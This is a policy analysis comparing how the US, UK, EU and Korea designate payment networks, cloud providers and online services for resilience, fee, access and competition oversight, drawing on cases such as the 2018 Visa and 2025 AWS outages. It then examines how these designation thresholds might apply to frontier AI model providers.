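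Visa and Mastercard were not on the list, most likely because the Council said in its 2011 rule that it expected to concentrate on large-value systems rather than low-value ones with ready alternatives. It declined, however, to exempt retail payment systems. Several commenters, including Mastercard and American Express, had argued against designating retail systems, and some pointed to the low value of the payments and the many alternatives. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, wanted the large credit card systems designated.

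That was a reasonable choice under the test Congress wrote. A shopper whose card fails can often use cash, and a day of lost sales is unlikely to bring down a bank. But the test gives little weight to harm outside the financial system. If a legislature copied the test for AI, a model provider would qualify only if its failure could spread trouble among banks, no matter how many hospitals or software companies relied on the provider.

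### The British test and the 2018 outage

The UK has two designation powers, and the Treasury has used both on Visa Europe. Under the Banking Act 2009, the Treasury can "recognise" a payment system, which places it under the Bank of England's supervision. It may do so if disruption to the system would be likely to threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, or to have serious consequences for businesses or other interests across the country. A card network can meet the second condition even if its disruption would not endanger any bank.

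The other power, in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, concerns economic regulation. When the Treasury designates a payment system under that Act, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) oversees it. The PSR's job is to promote competition, innovation and the interests of people who use payment systems. In March 2025, the government announced that it would merge the PSR into the Financial Conduct Authority, another financial regulator.

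On Friday 1 June 2018, Visa cards began failing across Europe. Nicky Morgan, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, told reporters that Visa processed a third of all UK spending. She wrote to the company for an explanation, and Charlotte Hogg, the chief executive of Visa Europe, replied with an eleven-page letter.

According to the letter, Visa had two data centres, and Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause* reports that either could process all of its European transactions alone. Each centre had a main switch to direct transactions and a backup. Data Center Dynamics' *Visa details cause of widespread outage, blames data center switch failure* quotes Hogg's explanation that a component in a switch at the primary centre had partly failed, which kept the backup from taking over. A complete failure would have been easier to handle. The primary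 centre kept trying to synchronise with the second, and the backlog of messages slowed the second centre too. Staff received the first alert at 14:35 but did not manage to shut off the faulty system until about 19:10. Tech Monitor noted that Visa had no software to detect this kind of failure automatically.

According to Visa's figures in Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage*, the disruption lasted until 00:45 the next morning and 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions failed, 2.4 million of them in the UK. The failures came in bursts, with 35 percent of transactions failing during one period of ten minutes and another of fifty, according to American Banker's *Visa blames European outage on systems it had been phasing out*. The PSR put the length of the failure at around six hours.

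The damage also spread to Visa's competitors. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Draft Specific Direction 9* (2019) records that some merchants stopped taking all cards, including those of other networks. A shopper carrying a Mastercard as a fallback could therefore still be unable to pay by card.

Visa hired the accounting firm EY to review the incident and accepted all of its recommendations. In March 2019 the Bank of England used its powers under the Banking Act to order Visa Europe to carry them out in full and to appoint another firm, PwC, to report on progress (Bank of England, 2019). The Bank stressed that this was not enforcement action and did not imply that Visa had broken any rule.

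EY found the authorisation system robust but criticised how Visa communicated during the outage. The Payment Systems Regulator therefore issued *Specific Direction 9* to make sure that banks, merchants and cardholders would get enough information in any future major incident. The direction expired on 31 May 2024.

A court deciding a product liability claim would have asked whether the switch was defective and who had suffered a loss. The Bank could require repairs without answering either question because the Treasury had already put Visa under the Bank's supervision. Neither of the Bank's directions compensated shops for lost sales.

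### The euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) started with numerical thresholds of the kind the American Council had rejected. Under a regulation it adopted in 2014, a payment system is systemically important if it meets at least two of four criteria. These are handling more than €10 billion of euro payments a day on average, holding a large share of the market, doing much of its business across borders, and settling payments for other financial infrastructure. Operators of these systems must meet binding requirements, and the ECB can order corrections and impose fines. In 2021 the ECB gave itself discretion to name systems that fall short of the thresholds, which brought it closer to the American approach.

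The criteria do not include whether a failure would spread from bank to bank, and a busy retail system can meet them. In 2020 the ECB designated the system that clears Mastercard payments in Europe as systemically important.

The ECB and the national central banks also oversee card schemes, the rules and brand under which banks issue and accept cards. Their current framework, adopted in November 2021, also covers digital wallets. It sets expectations against which central banks assess each scheme, but it lacks the direct legal force of the 2014 regulation. The same card company can therefore face stricter rules for its clearing system than for its scheme.

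### Resilience and access

Designation determines which firms come under oversight. All three jurisdictions based the duties of those firms on the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which international committees of central banks and securities regulators published in April 2012. Some of the 24 principles are specific. An operator should be able to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption. It should also hold enough liquid assets, funded by its owners, to cover at least six months of operating costs, and have a plan for recovery or an orderly wind-down. The six-month reserve is a continuity duty because it can keep the operator running while users move elsewhere.

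The principles also call for fair and open access under published, risk-based criteria, but they don't cap what an operator may charge. The access principle mainly covers financial firms that want to connect to a system, as do most access rules in national law. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires many payment systems to admit licensed payment firms on objective and non-discriminatory terms. In the UK, the PSR can order a system's operator to admit a payment firm.

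American law gives financial firms less help. A bank needs a "master account" at a regional Federal Reserve Bank to use the central bank's payment services directly. Custodia, a Wyoming bank specialising in digital assets, was legally eligible for an account, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City turned it down. A federal appeals court held that Reserve Banks may reject eligible applicants, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit*, 2026).

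Congress took a different approach to debit cards. The Durbin amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, requires each debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks and lets the merchant choose between them. This makes networks substitutable without requiring an official to decide whether a network's terms are fair.

### Caps on fees

Interchange fees are hard for competition to control, because the shop bears the cost while the customer chooses the card. A network can attract banks by raising the fee they receive, and few shops can refuse a card that many of their customers carry.

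In December 2015, the EU capped interchange fees on consumer cards at 0.2 percent of the purchase for debit and 0.3 percent for credit. The regulation itself sets those percentages, and they still apply. After Brexit took payments between the UK and the EU outside the caps, Visa and Mastercard raised the fees on online purchases across that border to 1.15 percent for debit and 1.5 percent for credit.

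The Durbin amendment required the Federal Reserve to write a standard for keeping debit card fees "reasonable and proportional" to the bank's costs. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents, according to the *Appellant Brief* (2026) of Linney's Pizza, a merchant challenging the final rule. In 2011 the Fed settled on 21 cents, plus 0.05 percent of the purchase to cover fraud losses and one cent for fraud prevention. The cap applies only to banks with at least $10 billion in assets, according to Merchants Payments Coalition's *Merchants Welcome Court Ruling on Debit Card Swipe Fees*.

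The two formulas favour different shops. This table applies both to the same purchases.

| Purchase | Maximum fee under the U.S. debit cap | Maximum fee at the EU debit rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 22 cents | 1 cent |
| $50 | 24.5 cents | 10 cents |
| $500 | 47 cents | $1.00 |

A café does far better under the European cap. Above about $147 the American cap is lower.

The American cap is now in doubt. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, argued that the Fed had counted costs that Congress told it to leave out. Lower courts ruled that the six-year limit for challenging the 2011 rule had passed. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the six years start when a rule first harms the person suing, so a new business can challenge an old federal rule.

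A district judge found the rule unlawful in August 2025 but put his order on hold during any appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND district court invalidates longstanding debit card interchange rule* (2025). Without that hold, the merchants who had won would have had no cap at all. On 26 October 2026 three judges of the Eighth Circuit unanimously agreed with him and held that the Fed must rewrite the rule. Their decision has no effect until the Fed has had the chance to appeal further, so the 2011 cap still applies, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026). A federal judge in Kentucky has upheld the same rule (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Pizzolato (2026), in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*, reported that the Sixth Circuit would hear a second challenge in October. If that court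 sides with the Fed, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the question.

Congress left credit cards out of the Durbin cap, so merchants have fought credit card fees through antitrust suits for two decades. Adams (2026) reported in *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* that a judge approved a settlement with the two companies in June 2026, but retailers' lobbyists attacked it within hours and analysts expected an appeal. Illinois passed its own limits on interchange fees, but in September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing them against federal credit unions, citing recent federal rules that override state law, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Judge adds credit unions to Illinois swipe fee injunction*.

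The European caps have been more stable partly because the legislature chose the numbers itself, so nobody can argue that an agency misread its instructions. The disadvantage is that only the legislature can change them.

### Refusing lawful merchants

Visa and Mastercard generally require a shop that accepts their debit or credit cards to take those cards from every issuing bank. Payment law doesn't require the networks to serve every shop in return. A lawful business usually has no right to an acquirer's services, and a network may set rules that exclude whole types of business. Some refusals are easy to justify, such as those based on fraud or a high rate of disputed payments. Networks also worry about their own liability. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed against Visa for continuing to process payments for the owner of Pornhub.

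In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard cut off donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of a crime. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected the donations, sued Valitor, which processed card payments in Iceland. In 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the service because ending it had breached its contract with DataCell. Contract law would not have helped an organisation that Valitor had never accepted as a customer.

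American courts have been stricter about officials who press payment networks to refuse customers. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site with an adult section. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court held that Dart had violated the First Amendment and ordered him to stop pressuring the networks. They remained free to refuse Backpage.

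It can also be hard to find out who made the decision. In July 2025 the online game shop Steam removed some adult games after pressure from payment companies. Mastercard denied that it had required any restrictions on games. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. The Missouri telephone company had similarly pointed to its patent licence when it refused to connect a telegraph company.

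Recent measures against "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts over a customer's views or lawful business, mostly concern banks. UK rules require payment firms to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing most accounts opened from 28 April 2026. This gives customers time to find another provider, but no right to stay. In August 2025 President Trump ordered US bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" when they examine banks, and to look for banks that had turned customers away over politics, religion or lawful business. The order removed one source of official pressure to refuse customers, but created no general duty to serve them.

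An earlier American rule came closer to such a duty. In January 2021 the regulator of national banks completed a "fair access" rule that would have let the largest banks refuse a customer only for failing measurable, impartial standards of risk set in advance. The regulator suspended the rule two weeks later, after a change of administration, and it never took effect. The Fair Access to Banking Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would revive that test for banks and bar card networks from excluding law-abiding customers on political or reputational grounds. Banks can measure fraud and unpaid debts, but an AI company would struggle to measure the risk that a particular customer will misuse a model.

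## Cloud providers and online platforms: supervision after dependence and outages

Visa and CHIPS were already part of the financial system when governments put them under special oversight. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing, the rental of processing power and storage over the internet, and no bank regulator has general authority over such companies. The EU and the UK based their oversight of these companies on their role as suppliers to banks and insurers, which have long had to answer to regulators for how they run their business, including any part they outsource. When many financial firms rely on one supplier, an authority can now designate it as a critical third party, meaning that its failure could disrupt many of them at once. Financial regulators may then demand information from the supplier and examine it directly.

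The supplier owes these duties only for what it sells to financial firms. A hospital that rents the same servers as a bank may benefit if Amazon makes them more reliable, but regulators do not consider the hospital's needs when they judge whether Amazon has met these duties.

### The EU: registers, inspections and recommendations

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. It requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information technology services. An authority that collects all the registers can see how many firms use the same supplier, which a single bank cannot tell from its own contracts.

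Three European authorities cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities used the registers. Working with national regulators, they assessed how much damage each provider's failure could do, whether the provider supported important functions, and how easily its customers could replace it. They notified the providers they considered critical, read their replies, and published a list of 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025.

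The list goes well beyond the big cloud companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the telecoms company Orange, Tata Consultancy Services, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group among the 19. The authorities are supposed to update the list every year, according to *DORA*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. But on 3 December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* still gave the number as 19 and reported no new designations, though officials expected specialist AI developers to qualify eventually.

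One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. Joint teams of European and national staff assess the provider's risks annually, examine some areas in depth, make recommendations and follow them up, according to XBRL International's *ESAS unveil guide to DORA oversight for critical tech providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* gives a total of about 30 supervisors from 2026. With fewer than two supervisors per provider, oversight will depend a lot on what the companies choose to show them.

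*Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (Springlex) lets the lead authority request documents, investigate, inspect, and later ask for reports on what the provider has done. The authority cannot order the provider to carry out a recommendation. A provider that declines must explain why, and Morgan Lewis notes that the authority may then make the refusal public. As a last resort, regulators can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

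According to Legiscope, a compliance software company, the authority can impose penalty payments only when a provider fails to comply with information requests, inspections or requests for follow-up reports, and only after at least 30 days. A provider that complies with these but ignores recommendations would owe nothing. Under the text reproduced by Springlex (2022), the maximum is 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day and €500 million over six months, or half a percent of annual turnover.

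Risk managers question how far the regime reaches. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators might still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The European Central Bank found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks started with a supplier (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). The two counts measure different things, but both suggest that most problems start elsewhere, usually inside the bank. The case for overseeing suppliers is that a failure at one of them can hit many banks at once.

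### The UK: powers first, names later

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* created the British powers, which came into force on 29 August 2023. The Treasury may designate a supplier if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how many and what kinds of financial firms use the supplier, and how much its services matter to activities essential to the financial system or the wider economy. It must also consult the regulators and give the supplier a chance to respond.

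Three regulators share the oversight: the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no one for eighteen months because the Treasury had not designated anyone.

On 10 July 2026 the Treasury named companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July. The Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, included polite responses from all four. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had already been preparing on the assumption that it would be named.

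The Treasury added five more financial technology specialists on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock supplies other financial institutions with its investment management software, Aladdin. According to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026), Form3 runs its payment services on several clouds at once, so it has already dealt with one of the main risks that worry regulators. The Treasury designated it anyway, because the test concerns what would happen if a supplier failed, however unlikely that is.

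The UK named its first critical third parties without a full set of contract registers. British financial firms will start submitting annual registers of their important suppliers on 18 March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, and the FCA expects the registers to help identify later candidates. Unlike DORA, the British law can also cover non-technology suppliers.

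### What a critical third party must do in Britain

The rules the PRA (2024) published start with six fundamental rules. A critical third party must:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. use due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. be open and cooperative with regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

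The first five apply only to "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. The sixth applies to everything the company supplies to financial firms. The Treasury designates a whole legal entity, as JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation* notes, but most of the duties apply to particular services. The regime does not cover storage that Amazon rents to an online shop.

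Eight more detailed requirements cover governance, risk management, suppliers further up the chain, technology and cyber security, changes to services, mapping, incidents and termination. Several have deadlines, and the table shows when these fall for the four companies designated in July.

| Duty | Deadline after designation | Date for the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment | 3 months, then a full one every year | 13 October 2026 |
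| Map of the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service | 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| Incident playbook | 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| Playbook exercise with a representative sample of financial customers | 12 months, then at least every two years | 13 July 2027 |

The company must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, regularly test whether it could stay within that level in "severe but plausible" circumstances, and tell its financial customers the results. The rules don't specify a level, whereas the international principles for payment systems set a two-hour target for restarting critical computers. Leaving the level to the company makes sense for services as varied as data storage and investment software, but a company could set itself an easy target, and the regulators would have to notice and object.

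After a serious incident, the company reports in three stages to the regulators and to the financial firms affected. The first report, due as soon as practicable, gives the cause, if known, and the expected recovery time. The company then sends an update whenever circumstances change significantly, and a final report on the root causes, the repairs and the chance of a recurrence. None of these reports has a deadline in hours.

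The termination requirement comes closest to a continuity duty. A critical third party must have arrangements for ending a systemic service in an orderly way, transferring it to another supplier where applicable, and returning customers' data in an accessible format. The rules don't require it to keep offering the service, accept a bank as a customer, or charge two banks the same price.

### Enforcement and cost

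The UK regulators can order a critical third party to take or refrain from a particular step, which their EU counterparts cannot do. If they give the order to reduce a threat to the financial system, the company cannot be liable for damages for obeying it in good faith. That protection could matter in an emergency, when helping one group of customers first might break a contract with another.

Regulators can also demand documents, commission an expert report, appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises. If a company breaks the rules, they can say so publicly, attach conditions to its services, or ban it from supplying financial firms. The new sections of the Act contain no power to fine a critical third party for a breach. Financial services law otherwise lets some private persons sue over broken regulatory rules, but Parliament excluded such claims against critical third parties,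 so a bank that loses money in an outage has to rely on its contract.

A ban would be hard to use against a large cloud company. The regulators must first be satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability, and the Treasury designated the company because losing its services could threaten that stability. A ban on new customers is more credible, since existing customers could keep using the services. The regulators will probably rely mostly on orders and publicity. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying that these companies are "under oversight, not supervision".

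EU providers pay annual fees to fund their oversight. On 24 November 2026, the UK regulators asked for views by 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own costs, including which measure of a company's size to base fees on. They also asked likely candidates for designation to provide data on their income from systemic services, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). An earlier consultation on the rules themselves received 62 responses. Suppliers wanted lower compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from suppliers.

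Financial firms in both places remain responsible for their own arrangements. Morgan Lewis expects some suppliers to argue that customers need fewer inspection rights in their contracts now that an authority inspects the suppliers. If many banks agreed, inspections by a small team of officials would replace many private ones.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Early on 20 October 2025, British time, a fault occurred in Amazon's group of data centres in northern Virginia. Amazon later explained that two automated programs had been updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services rely on. One program ran late and overwrote the new address record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as out of date, leaving no address. Staff restored the database in about three hours, but problems had built up in other services by then, and Amazon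 needed about fifteen hours to return everything to normal.

A blank record in Virginia caused Snapchat, Signal and the game Roblox to fail, along with services at Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. Many people in Britain had trouble reaching their bank.

Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the Treasury asking why it had not designated Amazon, more than two years after getting the power to do so. On 4 November the City Minister, Lucy Rigby, told the committee that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025). In January 2026 the committee asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The British law predated the outage, but the outage made the delay in using it much harder to defend.

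It is less clear whether designation would have prevented the outage. The Treasury designated Amazon's Luxembourg company, but the fault was in the United States. The rules apply wherever a company carries out its services, and they require it to map the parts of its group and supply chain that it depends on. The mapping should reveal a British bank's dependence on Virginia, but it would not necessarily have revealed a conflict between two pieces of Amazon's software that had previously worked together.

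On the day the authorities published the EU list of 19 providers, a fault at Cloudflare, which was not on the list, cut off ChatGPT and X for many users. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites.

### The Kakao fire and Korea's thresholds

South Korea regulates large online services directly, without going through the banks. Its strictest rules came after a fire.

On 15 October 2022, a battery caught fire in a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and the building's operator, SK C&C, cut the power. About 32,000 of Kakao's servers went down. More than 47 million people used the company's messaging app, KakaoTalk, in a country of about 52 million, and Kakao had added payments, taxis, maps and log-ins for other companies' websites. Kakao took more than 127 hours to restore all its services. Naver, Korea's largest search company, also had servers in the building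 but recovered its main services much sooner.

Government investigators found that Kakao had copies of much of its data elsewhere but kept the tools for switching to them only in Pangyo, so those tools failed too. One of Kakao's two chief executives resigned. Most users had paid nothing for KakaoTalk and had little to claim under a contract, and Kakao gave them free emoticons.

President Yoon Suk Yeol said that people experienced Kakao's network as national infrastructure even though a private company ran it. A bill to include data centres in national disaster planning had failed in 2020, after internet companies objected that it would duplicate existing rules. This time the National Assembly amended three laws within two months. The amended laws set the following thresholds.

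| Korean rule | Who comes under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Service stability (2020, extended after the fire) | Online services with at least 1 million daily users and at least 1 percent of the country's internet traffic | Keep enough capacity and backup; tell users about outages; report to the government each year |
| Disaster management (from 2023) | Online services with at least 10 million daily users or 2 percent of traffic | File and follow an annual disaster plan; report serious outages |
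| Disaster management (from 2023) | Data centres with at least 22,500 square metres of computer rooms or 40 megawatts of power capacity | The same, with measures to protect the building and its power supply |

A company can use the numbers to work out in advance whether it is covered, as some financial firms had wanted to be able to do under the American Council. The ministry in charge has used the rules. After KakaoTalk failed briefly three times in May 2024, the ministry attributed the failures to poorly tested updates and told Kakao to improve its procedures.

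The rules on private companies did not cover the government's own systems. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems. Some had no working backup at another site, although officials had spent three years telling Kakao to maintain such backups.

The Korean rules cover online services in general, so they apply to AI services that reach the thresholds. The lists the government published up to 2025 included no specialist model developer, such as OpenAI. They included Google and Naver, but because of their search and video businesses. A text chatbot can have millions of daily users and still fall short of the stability rule's traffic requirement, because text uses far less bandwidth than video. A model that other companies reach through an API is even harder to cover, because the people who depend on it count as users of those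 companies' apps. The Korean thresholds work well for identifying services that the public uses directly, like KakaoTalk.

### Making it easier to leave

Resilience rules do little to help customers switch suppliers. The EU addressed switching separately in the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025.

Under the Data Act, a cloud customer can start moving to a competitor, or back to its own computers, after no more than two months' notice. The old provider must then help complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers used to charge "egress" fees for taking data out of their clouds, but during a switch they may now recover only their costs, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Google and Microsoft cut transfer fees for European customers as the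 rules took effect.

These timetables help customers facing a price rise or a planned withdrawal, but they would not have helped on 20 October 2025, when customers would have needed to move in minutes. Moving the data is also easier than adapting the software. A company that has written its software around one provider's database has to rewrite some of it to use another's, and the Act's compatibility rules only partly deal with that.

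### The competition cases

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. It blamed egress fees (charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud), technical barriers, and Microsoft's higher prices for some of its software when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud.

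The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider both companies for "strategic market status", a designation that would let it write conduct rules for each. Both objected, arguing that cloud companies compete hard, invest heavily and face rapid change from AI, and that the CMA had given this too little weight. In March 2026 the CMA held off on the cloud designations after the two companies offered changes to their fees and to how well their services work with others. It said it would investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

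The European Commission opened cloud investigations on 18 November 2025, the same day the financial authorities published the DORA list. In two of them, it is assessing whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which would impose duties and prohibitions on how they treat business customers and rivals. Neither cloud business met the Act's ordinary thresholds, which rely partly on user numbers, so the Commission had to examine their position case by case. It aimed to finish within about a year. On 28 November, Google withdrew its complaint about Microsoft's cloud licensing, saying the new investigations would cover the problem.

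The companies designated in Britain mostly welcomed resilience oversight, which requires them to do more of what their customers already want. Bloomberg asked only for "a coherent global approach". The companies fought rules on switching and licensing much harder, which isn't surprising, because those rules threaten the income they get from customers who find it hard to leave.

### Cloud as a public utility

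Some American writers want oversight to go further. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) argues that three companies control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure and can set prices and terms with little accountability. It proposes that state utility commissions enforce open pricing, equal treatment and compatibility between clouds.

The article's first complaint is about prices. Start-ups get credits, big customers get discounts for large spending commitments, and a few AI developers get enormous amounts of computing power through partnerships on largely secret terms. The article compares these deals to the rebates that railways once gave Standard Oil. The comparison fits the partnerships, where the provider may own a stake in the customer, better than it fits ordinary bulk discounts, which even telephone law allows if they reflect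 lower costs.

The second complaint is that cloud providers can cut customers off. Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, citing Parler's failure to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler took about five weeks to get back online with another host. The case supports both sides, since Parler did find an alternative, but five weeks offline could put a smaller company out of business.

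Nie and colleagues also explain why this treatment may suit the cloud better than search engines or social media. Courts have been reluctant to treat those platforms as common carriers because the platforms tailor what each user sees. Computing power is uniform and easy to meter, more like electricity. An AI model's answers are not uniform, so the argument applies better to the servers a model runs on than to the model.

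The companies reply that they compete with one another. The CMA's finding that hardly any customers switch weakens that reply, because rivals can compete for new customers while charging existing ones as much as they will pay. A better objection to utility regulation is that regulators traditionally control who may enter the business, which could protect the three big companies from newcomers. State commissions would also be an odd choice of regulator, because a customer in Ohio may use servers in Virginia and Oregon on the same day.

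Requiring equal prices would not have prevented the loss of DynamoDB's address record. Legislators who are mainly worried about outages can copy the British testing and reporting rules without regulating prices. Those worried about favouritism or about what happened to Parler need a duty of equal treatment, because the testing and reporting rules do not address either problem.

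## Testing whether frontier model providers meet the threshold

Two British authorities have examined Amazon's cloud business. The Treasury concluded that a failure could threaten the financial system, which led to resilience rules, and the competition authority concluded that customers rarely leave, which led to negotiations over fees and compatibility. A frontier model provider could meet one of these tests but not the other, so a legislature has to decide which facts matter before it asks whether any provider has crossed a threshold.

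### Five questions

| Question | Duty that a "yes" would support |
|---|---|
| Do many important functions stop when the provider stops? | Resilience |
| Do users need longer to switch than they can afford to wait? | Resilience for outages, continuity for withdrawals |
| Do a few providers control supply? | Non-discrimination |
| Would many users fail at the same moment? | Resilience, with exercises that involve several customers at once |
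| Do existing rules leave part of the risk uncovered? | Whichever duty fills the gap |

A function is important if its failure hurts people besides the customer, as with a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's record system. The number of users is a poor guide to importance. An outage that affected four large banks could delay payments across a country, while one that affected ten million people asking a chatbot for recipes would do very little harm.

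Switching time should be compared with how long the user can go without the service. Suppose a bank needs six weeks to move its fraud checks to another model and can do without them for four hours. An outage longer than that would hurt the bank badly, because it would not have six weeks' warning. A model retirement announced three months ahead would be only a nuisance, because the bank would have time to switch. The bank therefore needs a resilient provider but not a longer notice period.

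Concentration matters most to a customer whom a provider refuses to serve or treats worse than that customer's rival. If ten providers sell equally good models, the customer can go to one of the other nine. Concentration also makes simultaneous failure more likely, but ten providers could still fail together if they all rent servers from the same cloud company.

A group of bankers, technologists and academics who advise British regulators distinguished between sudden and gradual simultaneous failures in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). After a provider's outage, trouble could spread between firms within minutes. If a model makes the same mistake at many firms, the errors may build up gradually and go unnoticed until someone compares results across firms. A duty to stay online would not prevent these gradual failures.

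When a British bank uses a model through Amazon's cloud, the rules for critical third parties may already cover the service, but they do not apply if the bank buys the same model directly from a developer that the Treasury has not designated.

### DORA: counting customers, then counting the stuck ones

Four existing tests show what a trigger for AI providers might look like. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is the most numerical of them. Article 31 sets out four criteria for designating a technology supplier as critical: the effect that its failure would have on financial services, the importance of the firms that rely on it, whether they rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns most of this into thresholds. In a first step, a supplier must meet all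 of the following:

- It supports critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the firms in at least one category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets.
- Its bank customers include one global systemically important institution, or three other systemically important ones, or one of the latter with a score above 3,000 on the scale regulators use to rank them.
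- Its other customers include one clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository that regulators consider systemic, or three systemic firms of other kinds.
- For at least 10 percent of the firms in a category, no alternative supplier has the capacity to take over, or moving would be "highly difficult".

Officials use their judgement only after that. They consider how badly losing the service would harm its users, whether those users depend on one another, whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers, and whether real alternatives exist.

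The replacement threshold is stricter than it looks because it is a share of all firms in the category, not just the supplier's customers. A supplier that serves 12 percent of banks meets it only if ten in every twelve of those banks would find it very hard to leave, while a supplier that serves 60 percent needs only one in six. Specialist AI developers with a modest share of the banking market will therefore tend to fail this part of the test, even if some of their customers would struggle to replace them.

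The threshold also doesn't account for firms' size, so a small savings bank that can't switch suppliers counts as much as a global one. That is odd, since the regulation uses both firms' assets and the number of firms to measure how widely the supplier is used.

The European authorities draw mainly on the registers of contracts that financial firms keep. They may rely on information from the end of the previous year, which can be out of date because AI changes quickly. But the regulation extends the assessment to subcontractors, so the authorities may still see a model that a bank uses through a cloud company's service.

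### The UK: an opinion

Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), whether a supplier qualifies depends entirely on whether the Treasury thinks its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. The section contains no thresholds. The Treasury may assess the supplier's services individually or together, so a supplier whose products are each fairly minor can still qualify.

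The Treasury must consider how much the supplier's services matter to "essential" activities, as well as the number and type of its financial customers. These activities include those essential to the British economy as a whole, wherever they take place and whoever carries them out. The Treasury can therefore consider hospitals' or retailers' reliance on a model, but that reliance is never enough by itself, because the threat has to be to the financial system.

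Section 312L does not mention substitutability. The Treasury can consider it, since a supplier that banks can replace in an hour poses little threat to financial stability, but nobody has to measure it. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the Treasury generally acts on a recommendation from the regulators, but it can designate a supplier without one and can remove a designation as markets change.

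A threshold based on opinion can be adapted to a market that changes every few months. But this flexibility means a supplier cannot work out from its own customer list whether it will be the next to meet it.

### The EU AI Act: reach as one factor among seven

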